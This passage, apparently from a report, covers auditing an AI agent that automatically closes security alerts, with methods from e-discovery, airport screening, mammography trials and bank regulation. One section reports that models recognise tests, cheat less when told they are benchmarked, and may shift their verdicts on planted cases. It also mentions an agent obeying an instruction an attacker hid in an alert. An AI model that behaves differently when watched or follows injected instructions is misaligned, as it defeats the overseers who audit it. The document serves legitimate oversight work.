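With the larger step, one find can push the threshold across most of its range, and analysts would have to review nearly everything until the threshold drifted down again. The smaller step keeps the threshold steady, but the guarantee means little for years. At the Illinois base rate, both waiting times would be 100 times as long, so the shorter would be about 55 years.

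These are worst cases, and the method usually came close to its target in experiments on screening unsafe responses, annotating interviews and labelling data. But 21% and 30% of the responses in the two safety data sets were unsafe, while only 1% of the alerts in the worked example are real. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform in a SOC.

For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. Its guarantee improves with the number of alerts, which grows much faster. With the smaller step size and a target of 0.1%, or 10 misses in 10,000 alerts, the SOC could be sure of averaging no more than about 13 misses a day over a year. But this target is also easier to meet. At the Illinois base rate, an agent could close every alert and still keep misses well below 0.1% of alerts.

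Both versions also let the amount of review vary. Gibbs and colleagues try to minimize the number of reviews but don't cap it. In the worked example, the agent has to escalate about 700 alerts to catch 95% of the real ones. If the SOC set *α* to 5%, the rule would settle at roughly 700 reviews below the threshold and 93 spot checks, or 793 a day. The analysts can do only 600, so they would have to skip some of the required reviews, and the guarantee would no longer apply. A SOC with fixed capacity can still use the rule to find out how many reviews its target requires and decide whether to hire more analysts or accept a lower detection rate.

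### What elusion tests leave out

Gibbs and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right. Lawyers have learned in practice how much depends on that assumption. In large US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Software ranks millions of documents, and reviewers read from the top of the list until few relevant ones turn up. The unread documents correspond to automatically closed alerts.

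Lawyers usually check for missed documents with an elusion test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes this as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The test has become popular partly because sampling the whole collection takes a lot of work when relevant documents are rare. Lawyers use the sample to estimate recall, or the detection rate, by dividing the number of relevant documents found by that number plus the estimated number of relevant documents left unread.

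The ACEDS article *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented collection of five million documents to show what can go wrong.

| Documents | Number | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewer marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

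An elusion test uses only the last row and gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Including the reviewers' mistakes lowers recall to 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%, because reviewers read and wrongly rejected most of the lost documents.

The example is extreme because it assumes that 40% of rejected documents were relevant, and its author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the article also cites real results. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test found no relevant documents among the unread ones and put recall at 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier classifications, recall was 64%. In a 2024 comparison of review tools, elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances.

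Judges have begun to ask for more than an elusion test. In a price-fixing case about broiler chickens, the court ordered a sample of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unreviewed. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, an expert had to review them in one mixed set. Courts later ordered the same approach in litigation against Uber and over insulin prices, after defendants had proposed relying on elusion tests.

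The SOC's audit has the same gap. If analysts recognise 95% of the 90 real alerts that reach them each day, they dismiss the other four or five. These dismissals do not lower the agent's detection rate, because the alerts did reach a person, but the attacks still go ahead. The analysts' misses are also easier to find than the agent's, because 1.1% of the about 415 escalated alerts that analysts dismiss each day are real, ten times the rate among the alerts that the agent closes.

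The SOC could use 25 of its 100 daily audit reviews to have a second analyst recheck alerts that the first analyst dismissed. It would then need 40 days instead of 30 to review 3,000 closed alerts. The 1,000 alerts rechecked in that time would include about 11 real ones.

### Blind review and mistakes in the audit

The reviewer in an audit should not know what the agent or an earlier analyst decided. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimate of recall is valid only if it rests on judgments independent of the process being tested. Legal teams often use the same decisions to train the software, determine when to stop and check the result.

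Farahat's study offers some evidence that extra information can sway a reviewer. A person judged whether each of 200 job postings was remote, first with the salary visible and later with it hidden. The person's decisions followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true difference could have been close to zero. A language model that did the same task twice showed no such effect.

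In a SOC, an analyst who knows an alert comes from the closed pile also knows it has only about one chance in 950 of being real. The SOC can make an alert's source harder to guess by mixing closed alerts with dismissed ones and a few planted cases whose answers it already knows. The software should hide the agent's verdict, score and notes, but let the analyst search the same logs.

Reviewers also need a written definition of a real alert. Farahat's two readers, one of them a language model, agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings before they settled their differences, which were mostly about what counted as remote work. At the Illinois SOC, where failed attacks vastly outnumbered successful ones, an auditor who counted both as real could report a miss rate thousands of times as high as that of a colleague who counted only successful attacks.

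Some alerts will remain unclear even with a good definition. Farahat calculates the results twice, under different assumptions about the unclear postings. The SOC could do the same. If its monthly audit found three real alerts and two that nobody could settle, it could report a range from 9.5 misses a day, if neither unclear alert was real, to 16, if both were.

When reviewers overlook real cases, the audit makes the agent look better than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit on the miss rate by the lowest share of real cases that reviewers can be relied on to recognise. In the worked example, the upper limit rises from 28 misses a day to 29 if that share is 95%, and to 40 if it is 70%. At 70%, the lowest plausible detection rate falls from 76% to 69%.

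False finds distort the estimate in the other direction. If auditors wrongly label just one harmless alert in 1,000 as real, a month's audit will produce about three false finds, as many as the true ones, and the estimated miss rate will double. The SOC can prevent most of this error by asking a second analyst to confirm each find, which takes only a few extra reviews a month. Checking for overlooked alerts takes far more reviews, because they could be anywhere among the nearly 3,000 that the auditors called harmless.

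## Checking triage with planted cases and later outcomes

If only one alert in 10,000 is real, a month of random audits will almost certainly find no misses, whether the agent is good or mediocre. The SOC then has to get its evidence by staging attacks, waiting for missed attacks to do visible harm, looking for them with a second detector, or drawing what conclusions it can from misses that analysts happened to find.

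### Planting cases with known answers

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way all day. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener immediately learns whether the item was planted and then checks the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

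The researchers also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who spotted more planted images also found more of the real items, so the images measure skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

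One reason is that planted images can look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Screeners may also have come to recognise images that the airport had not replaced. The average score rose over the four years, but the data can't show how much of the rise came from familiarity rather than skill.

The tests also became less informative as scores rose. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, most screeners scored so high that the same reliability required 189 images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

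People can give a test away too. US airports run covert tests in which role players carry prohibited items through security. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of ten airports told GAO they struggled to find role players the screeners would not recognise.

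A SOC can plant attacks by having its own testers carry them out on its network. Suppose it stages 10 a day for 30 days, each setting off one alert, and the agent escalates 270 of the 300. The estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%. The month of random audits in the worked example gave a wider range, 76% to 98%. The precision of planting doesn't depend on how rare real attacks are, because the SOC decides how many to stage.

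The same cases also test the analysts. If the analysts recognise 257 of the 270 that reach them, they catch 95% of those, and the agent and analysts together catch 86% of all 300. The planted cases take up nine reviews a day and raise daily escalations to 509, still under the limit of about 514 that protects the audit. With ten analysts, each would see about 100 planted cases in 16 weeks.

However, the narrow interval applies only to the kinds of attack that the SOC stages. Suppose the agent catches 90% of those but only half of another kind, which makes up a fifth of real attacks. Its detection rate across all real attacks is then 82%, but staging thousands more attacks of the same kinds as before would still give an estimate near 90%.

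The testers should carry out each attack on a real machine instead of inserting an alert. Agents often close an alert when their searches find nothing, and an inserted alert has no activity behind it to find. Someone outside the SOC should keep the list of planted cases where neither the agent nor the analysts can read it. That person should also stop the response before anyone shuts down a server or calls the police.

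Planted cases can also make reviewers better at finding cases of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for two letters that each appeared in about a tenth of the displays, and found 68% of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained one of the letters, the students found 76% of the rare ones. In another experiment, the extra displays always contained the same letter, and students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A SOC that keeps staging the same attack may therefore train its analysts to look for that attack. It should vary the attacks and not assume that analysts will do as well after the tests stop.

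### Replaying past cases

A method that takes less work is to give a new agent old alerts whose outcomes are known. OpenAI tests new models similarly, by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write another. It uses the results to forecast how the new model will behave, then checks those forecasts against real use after release. A SOC would remove the old verdict and notes from each alert and hide anything recorded after the alert. If the agent can see that an employee's password was reset the next morning, it can guess the answer.

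The archive mostly contains attacks that the old agent caught, because nobody confirmed the ones it missed. Suppose the old agent caught 90% of attacks, and the new agent catches 95% of those but only half of the rest. The replay gives a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate is 90.5%. A replay is still a useful check before every upgrade, because it can show that the new agent misses attacks the old one caught.

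Analysts can review replayed cases too. They may remember the big incidents, so the SOC should choose ordinary ones that a colleague handled.

### When the agent recognises the test

Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave records of tests and real conversations to 12 models and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores are probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Most of the tests were also standard benchmarks, which should be easier to spot than an attack staged on a working network.

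It is harder to predict what a model will do once it suspects a test. An agent might investigate a planted alert more thoroughly than usual and so look better than it is, or it might close the alert because no real attack is under way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

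*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six other models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose changed results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. An agent might therefore close a planted attack if it thinks the case is testing whether it escalates too much.

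Since the error can go either way, a SOC can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from the agent's score. Developers' own figures may not help either. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

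The SOC can check whether the agent can tell planted alerts from real ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use, but cautions that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. For a stricter check, the SOC can mix planted alerts with real ones from the archive and ask the agent's underlying model to pick out the planted ones. If the model does much better than chance, the SOC should make the planted alerts more realistic before trusting the results. The SOC can also compare how many searches the agent makes on planted alerts and on similar ordinary ones.

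### Waiting for missed cases to surface

Some missed cases come to light later, such as when a customer reports a theft or a patient develops symptoms. The SOC can keep a searchable record of every closed alert, set a follow-up period in advance, and trace each incident discovered in that period back to any alerts the agent closed. Harm can surface from any of these alerts, whereas an audit of 100 a day covers about 1% of them.

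The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on 105,934 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them detect cancer. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

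| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports earlier results from the trial: with AI support, radiologists' reading fell by 44% and cancers detected rose by 29%.

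ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a rise of 18%. The researchers had set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it passed that test narrowly.

The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to the women screened. The rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Finding them raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the women.

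The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI can safely decide which scans need a second radiologist, but at least one radiologist read every scan, so the results don't support closing cases automatically.

Outcomes mislead a SOC mainly when harm stays hidden. Suppose the agent closes 300 alerts about real attacks in a month, and the SOC learns of only 120 of them within 90 days. If it assumes that 60% of missed attacks surface in that time, it will estimate 200 misses and a detection rate of 93%. If it assumes 20%, the estimates become 600 misses and 82%. Espionage is also less likely to surface than ransomware, so the known misses are not typical.

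Random assignment avoids part of this problem, as it did in MASAI. A SOC could randomly assign half its machines to a new agent and leave the rest with the old one. If missed attacks are equally likely to surface in both groups, the SOC can compare the agents without knowing that likelihood. It should assign whole machines, or better still whole departments, because one intrusion can set off many alerts. The drawback is that results can take years. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its final results came out in January 2026.

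### Comparing the agent with an independent detector

A second detector can find attacks the agent missed, so the SOC doesn't have to wait for harm to reveal them. The SOC can also use the overlap between the detector's finds and the agent's to estimate how many attacks both missed. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

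Suppose that over ten days the agent escalates 900 real alerts. A separate system, which watches for unusual transfers of data and does not know the agent's verdicts, flags 500 real alerts, including 450 of the agent's. The estimated total is

total = *A* × *B* ÷ *both* = 900 × 500 ÷ 450 = 1,000

The agent therefore caught 90% and missed 100. The second detector found 50 of those, and the other 50 escaped both.

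This works only if the second detector is equally likely to find an attack whether or not the agent caught it. Usually some attacks are hard for both. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attacks are well disguised:

| | Agent catches | Second detector catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 plain attacks | 760 | 480 | 456 |
| 200 disguised attacks | 140 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 900 | 500 | 470 |

The formula now gives a total of 957, so the SOC would estimate 57 misses instead of 100. In the worst case, the second detector catches nothing that the agent missed, so the overlap is 500 and the SOC would estimate no misses. If the second detector is instead especially good at finding what the agent misses, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

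Two agents built on the same model are a poor choice for this. In the ALERT-BENCH test, five methods using the same model each missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. All five missed 26 of the same alerts, compared with about nine expected if their misses had been independent. A second detector should use a different method and different data, such as network traffic if the agent relies mostly on records from individual computers.

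Small numbers also make the estimate unreliable. If there is only one real alert a day, the agent might find 27 in a month and the second detector 15. If 13 of those are the same alerts, the estimate is that the agent missed four, but if 15 are the same, the estimate is zero. People must also confirm every find, because false alarms that only one detector raises inflate the estimated total. If the second detector flags 100 closed alerts a day, checking them will use up the SOC's whole audit allowance.

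### What non-random review can still prove

Analysts sometimes reopen closed alerts on a hunch. The mistakes they find set an upper limit on how well the agent could have performed, even though the reopened alerts are not a random sample. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) works out such limits for basketball referees. The NBA reviews the last two minutes of close games and publishes a verdict on every foul called. It lists plays without a call only if its reviewers consider them important.

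In 223 games from the 2015–16 season, the league listed 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones. If it listed every missed foul, referees called 591 ÷ 761, or 77.7%, of the true fouls. Any missed fouls that it left out can only lower that share, so 77.7% is a ceiling however the reviewers chose. If the league listed a share *k* of the missed fouls, then

share called = 591 ÷ (591 + 170 ÷ *k*)

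| Share of missed fouls listed | Share of true fouls called |
|---|---|
| 100% | 77.7% |
| 80% | 73.6% |
| 60% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 58.2% |
| 30% | 51.1% |

There is no useful floor. If every close encounter without a whistle had been a foul, referees would have called only 2.4% of them.

In the worked example, analysts confirm up to 2,700 real alerts a month among those the agent escalates. If they also find 150 real alerts by reopening closed ones, the agent caught at most 2,700 ÷ 2,850, or 94.7%. That proves the agent missed a 95% target that month, however analysts chose which alerts to reopen. If those 150 were only half of the real alerts the agent missed, its detection rate was 90%. U.S. Bank's look-back gave the same kind of evidence, since its late reports were a minimum count of what the bank had missed.

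But a high ceiling may only mean that nobody looked for misses. In the season's other 187 reviewed games, nearly all of them later, the league listed 1.26 missed fouls a game instead of 0.76, and the ceiling fell to 69.3%. Referees may have missed more fouls, or the league may have listed more of the fouls they missed. A SOC should therefore report both the ceiling and the number of closed alerts its analysts reopened.

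Non-random reviews can also support comparisons between groups. Referees called 57% of the listed true fouls in one type of screen, where a player blocks a defender's path, and 84% of the others. If the league left out the same share of missed fouls in both groups, referees really did miss a larger share of the fouls on these screens. After adjusting for how much each play looked like a typical foul, Guan and Zhou calculate that the share of missed fouls the league lists would have to be 2.7 times as high for these screens as for the others to explain the gap. A SOC could do the same calculation if its agent seemed to miss more attacks on contractors' accounts than on employees'.

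Such reviews are less reliable for judging the agent's scores. Guan and Zhou tested whether a model of referees' calls could separate the missed fouls that reviewers listed from the plays they listed as rightly not called. The model did no better than chance, possibly because reviewers chose harmless plays that looked like fouls. Analysts who reopen only suspicious-looking alerts would create the same problem.

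### Choosing a method

Planted cases give the quickest warning, and later outcomes are the best check on whether the planted cases were realistic. A SOC that can add only one new measure should stage attacks, unless most missed cases soon come to light anyway, as card fraud does when customers report it.

| Method | Delay | When real cases are very rare | Main cost | Use it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
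| Planted cases | Days to weeks | Works well, for the kinds planted | Staging attacks, and about nine reviews a day in the example | Test the agent and analysts together |
| Replayed cases | Hours to days | Works if the archive has enough known cases | Preparing old records | Check a new agent before an upgrade |
| Later outcomes | Months to years | Works if harm surfaces and the follow-up is large or long | Keeping records and tracing incidents | Find out what misses led to, or compare two agents |
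| Independent detector | Days to weeks | Finds individual misses, but estimates are unstable | A second system, and reviews of what it flags | Look for attacks that the agent can't see |
| Bounds from non-random review | None once the finds are in | Gives a ceiling only if someone finds a miss | Almost none beyond the reviews already done | Prove that the agent has fallen short of a target |

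## Assigning responsibility and keeping records that can be audited

Finding missed cases does little good unless someone has the duty and the money to respond. U.S. Bank's own tests showed that its alert caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity, and its managers stopped the tests. An organisation should decide who sets an agent's limits, and who can check the agent's work without that person's permission, before the agent closes its first alert.

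### Who sets the threshold and who may change it

A threshold for closing alerts combines a judgement about acceptable harm with a technical estimate. Someone has to decide how many missed attacks the organisation will tolerate, and someone has to work out which threshold keeps misses below that number. An engineer can do the second job but has no authority to do the first. The SOC in the worked example might divide the work like this:

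| Decision | Who makes it | Check on that person |
|---|---|---|
| How many misses to tolerate, which categories always go to a person, and how many analysts to employ | The executive who answers for the losses | The board sees the audit results |
| The threshold that keeps misses within the limit | The head of the SOC | The auditor receives every change the same day |
| A new model, prompt, data source or exclusion | An engineer proposes it and the head of the SOC approves it | Someone outside the engineering team runs the replay test |
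| Whether to close a particular alert | The agent, within its limits | The auditor samples closed alerts |
| Whether the closures were right | The auditor | A second analyst confirms each miss |

One executive should control both the limit on missed attacks and the staffing budget. Otherwise one person can promise to catch 90% of attacks while another pays for only enough analysts to catch 80%, and each can blame the other for the shortfall.

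Any analyst on shift should be able to make the agent escalate more cases without approval, because waiting for it could let an attack proceed. Extra escalations soon fill the queue, though, so the change should expire after a day unless the head of the security operations center confirms it. Making the agent close more cases is rarely urgent and should always require approval first.

Naming a responsible person also makes warnings harder to ignore. In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the bank's violations. FinCEN relied heavily on what he was in a position to know. Two subordinates had said that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and staff memos and the OCC had given the staffing warnings described above. FinCEN had also acted publicly against other banks for the same practice.

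ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported that some people thought the penalty might be illegal, because technically only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a bank's programme. If that were right, an executive who controlled staffing could ignore warnings at no personal risk, while the officer who gave them took the blame.

In its proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), FinCEN considers the officer's authority, independence and access to resources critical, and it would generally not accept someone whose other duties interfere with the role. A SOC can apply the same test to its own head. If that person can't hire analysts, lower the threshold or take a shortfall to someone who can, they are responsible for the problem but lack the power to fix it.

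### What a record of an automatic closure must hold

An outsider who has only the record should be able to decide the case again and tell whether the agent stayed within its limits. The table shows what the record needs to include, using the certutil alert that turned out to be a nightly backup as an example.

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The alert as the agent received it | All text and fields, with a note of anything cut for length | Whether the agent had the relevant facts |
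| Each search, with its period and results | The same command on the previous 30 nights: 30 matches, copied in full | Whether the evidence supports the verdict |
| Failed searches and gaps in the logs | None | Whether "found nothing" means anything |
| Score and threshold at that moment | 0.1% chance of being real; escalation above 2.5% | Whether the agent followed its rule |
| Queue at that moment | 12 alerts waiting, 310 of the day's 500 places used | Whether the agent would have escalated it on a quieter day |
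| Versions in use | Model, prompt, tools and exclusions | Which other closures to recheck if a version proves faulty |
| Chance of selection for audit | 1 in 150 | How many closed alerts this one represents |
| Outcome and reason | Closed as harmless: nightly backup, no outgoing transfer. Not checked: USB drives | Whether the agent judged the case or ran out of room |

If the threshold for closing alerts changes with the workload, the log should include the queue length as well as the alert's score, because the score alone doesn't show why the agent closed the alert. The security operations center (SOC) can then count how many alerts the agent closed each month only because analysts were busy. The SOC should include that count in its report to whoever controls the budget.

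The agent's stated reason is the least reliable entry, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its verdict. An auditor should decide the case from the alert and the search results before reading the agent's reason. Ordinary software should write everything in the record except this reason, and nobody, including the agent, should be able to change an entry afterwards. AIDA's ledger already works this way. Corrections go in as new entries, so the original mistake stays visible.

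Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a full record. The same model can reach different verdicts on the same logs, as it often did in Eilertsen and colleagues' repeated runs, and a vendor may withdraw the model. A second run can reveal inconsistent verdicts but not the evidence the agent had the first time.

A SOC can test its records before it needs them by asking an analyst from another team to decide a sample of closed alerts from the records alone. If the analyst can't decide 20 out of 100, the SOC can't properly audit about a fifth of its closures, however many reviewers it has.

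### How long to keep the records

Storage is cheap enough that it should not determine which records to keep. AIDA processed about 37,000 tokens per alert, or roughly 150 kilobytes of text. At that size, 9,500 closures a day would produce 1.4 gigabytes of records daily and about 2.6 terabytes over five years, which fits on one disk.

It is better to base the retention period for records on how long a missed case takes to surface. Houston's police could not have returned in 2024 to cases they had suspended in 2016 if the files had been destroyed. An intruder may stay hidden for longer than a company keeps its network logs, so the record of a closed case needs copies of the search results, not just links to them. If the logs are deleted after 90 days, a link will be useless in most investigations of old closures.

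Keeping every record forever is risky because the archive would hold details of employees' logins and customers' payments, and a thief who read it would learn what the agent overlooks. A SOC might keep full records for two years, then a summary listing the alert, score, outcome and versions for another three. It should stop deleting records in any category where it has just found a miss.

US banks must keep suspicious activity reports and their supporting documents for five years, but an alert that an agent closes produces no report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks they do not have to document a decision not to file a report. A bank can therefore comply with the reporting rules and still have almost nothing to show an auditor about the cases it closed.

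### An auditor who can reopen cases

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, has a useful standard for people who check models. It calls their work "effective challenge" and recommends that they have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An expert who works for the head of the SOC may not be independent enough, and an outside consultant lacks standing if nobody has to respond to their reports.

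FinCEN's proposal is more specific about who can independently test a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. The officer who runs the programme generally could not test it, and neither could anyone who reports to that officer. The proposal would also rule out consultants who had helped design the procedures or train the staff, and it would not count a regulator's examination as the bank's own test. A small bank could use employees from an unrelated department or share a tester with other banks.

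By the same reasoning, neither the vendor of a triage agent nor a second agent built on the same model should audit it. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators similarly note that when models share data or assumptions, one fault can affect them all at once.

The auditor needs to be able to draw the sample, see the logs behind any record and send a closed case back to an analyst without permission from the head of the SOC. Reopening cases takes little capacity. If the auditor finds three real alerts and two unclear ones in a month, analysts have five more cases to review, plus a search for other closures involving the same machines or accounts. The head of the SOC should have to answer each finding by a set date, and the auditor should report late answers to the board.

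FinCEN warns auditors against substituting their own subjective judgement for the bank's. This is hard to follow when auditors reopen cases, because deciding whether a closed alert was real always takes some judgement. A workable boundary is to let auditors apply the organisation's written definition of a real case but not change how many misses it tolerates. An auditor could report that the agent closes 20 real alerts a day when the limit is ten, but the executive and the board should decide whether ten is the right limit.

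An organisation can be penalised for obstructing the people who check its work, separately from any penalty for the work itself. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a $50 million settlement in July 2026 between Swedbank and New York's financial regulator. The penalty was for withholding information from the regulator, not for any failure to control money laundering.

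### When to stop closing a category automatically

Some findings should stop automatic closing in a category at once, without any statistics:

- A log the agent relies on has stopped recording.
- A record describes a search that never ran.
- Somebody changed the model, the prompt or an exclusion without testing it.
- The agent followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in an alert.

A single missed attack may be an occasional miss that the SOC has agreed to tolerate, or the first sign of a serious fault. Suppose an audit finds one in a category where the agent closes 400 alerts a day. The auditor can check another 100 randomly chosen closed alerts from that category, excluding the one already found, and stop automatic closing if too many are real attacks.

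| True miss rate in the category | Chance of finding at least one more | Chance of finding at least two more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (normal in the example) | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 26% |
| 3% | 95% | 80% |

Stopping after one more miss is found would catch most serious faults but would raise a false alarm in about one check in ten. Requiring two would nearly eliminate false alarms but would fail to detect a tenfold rise in the miss rate about three times in four. The first rule suits categories where a missed attack would be very harmful, and the second suits routine ones. Each check uses a day's audit reviews, so the SOC should set aside some capacity for them. It should also keep these results out of the monthly estimate, because the auditor chose this category after finding a miss in it.

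Analysts can't take on another 400 reviews a day, so they can't review every alert once automatic closing stops. The agent can still investigate and rank these alerts, but it may no longer record any of them as harmless. Those that rank high enough go to analysts, and the agent closes the rest as unreviewed. The unreviewed alerts appear in the daily shortfall report, which puts pressure on the SOC to fix the fault quickly.

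The engineers who fixed the agent shouldn't decide when it may resume. The auditor should first review a fresh sample of its verdicts, and 299 without a miss would rule out a miss rate above 1%. The SOC also has to recheck the alerts that the agent closed while it was faulty. If the fault began with a new prompt 30 days earlier, there are about 12,000 of them. The version numbers in the records identify these alerts, and the repaired agent can rank them again so that analysts start with the most suspicious.

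### US bank rules in December 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC published it with Bulletin 2026-13.

The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank uses a fixed rule to raise an alert, a statistical model to score it and a language-model agent to close it, the guidance covers only the scoring model. Banks must work out suitable controls for the agent from their own risk management practices, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points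 out how much this leaves to them.

The guidance is advisory, even for the scoring model. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. As of April, they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

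The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, mainly covers the systems that the April guidance left out. "Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for AI. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. A basic agent that can initiate payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. On that view, a triage agent that closes cases no person has seen deserves strict control, even though it only changes a case's status.

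The OCC's framework has 16 components, including human oversight, documentation and independent challenge. But it does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner can use the framework to decide what to ask about closed alerts, but it doesn't require a bank to sample them.

Bank examiners are asking more questions about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had begun to come up in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published a set of questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

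FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 would affect triage more directly. It would write into regulation the principle, from a 2020 law, that banks should direct "more attention and resources" to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every suspicious transaction, and it does not want examiners to second-guess reasonable choices. The rule would make it easier to defend closing low-risk alerts without review.

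The bank would still have to show that it based its choices on a documented assessment of its risks. FinCEN warns, for example, against automatically dismissing signs of structuring (splitting up cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold) without checking for a link to crimes such as drug trafficking. A bank whose agent closed every such alert as low value would be doing what FinCEN warns against.

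The proposal would also make it harder to punish a bank. Once a bank had properly designed its programme, FinCEN and the agencies acting for it could take significant action under the programme rule only if the bank had a significant or systemic failure in carrying it out. FinCEN's examples of such failures include consistently ignoring warnings as resources become inadequate, and running monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions. U.S. Bank did both. FinCEN also lists ways a bank might learn of a problem, including independent tests, reports of backlogs and staff concerns.

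The rule is not final, so the existing requirements still apply. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026, and Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' plans as proposals in late October. BDO, an accounting and consulting firm, says FinCEN has given no target date and banks would have about 12 months to comply. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July, which omits the requirement to consult FinCEN 30 days before a significant action.

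### New York and the European Union

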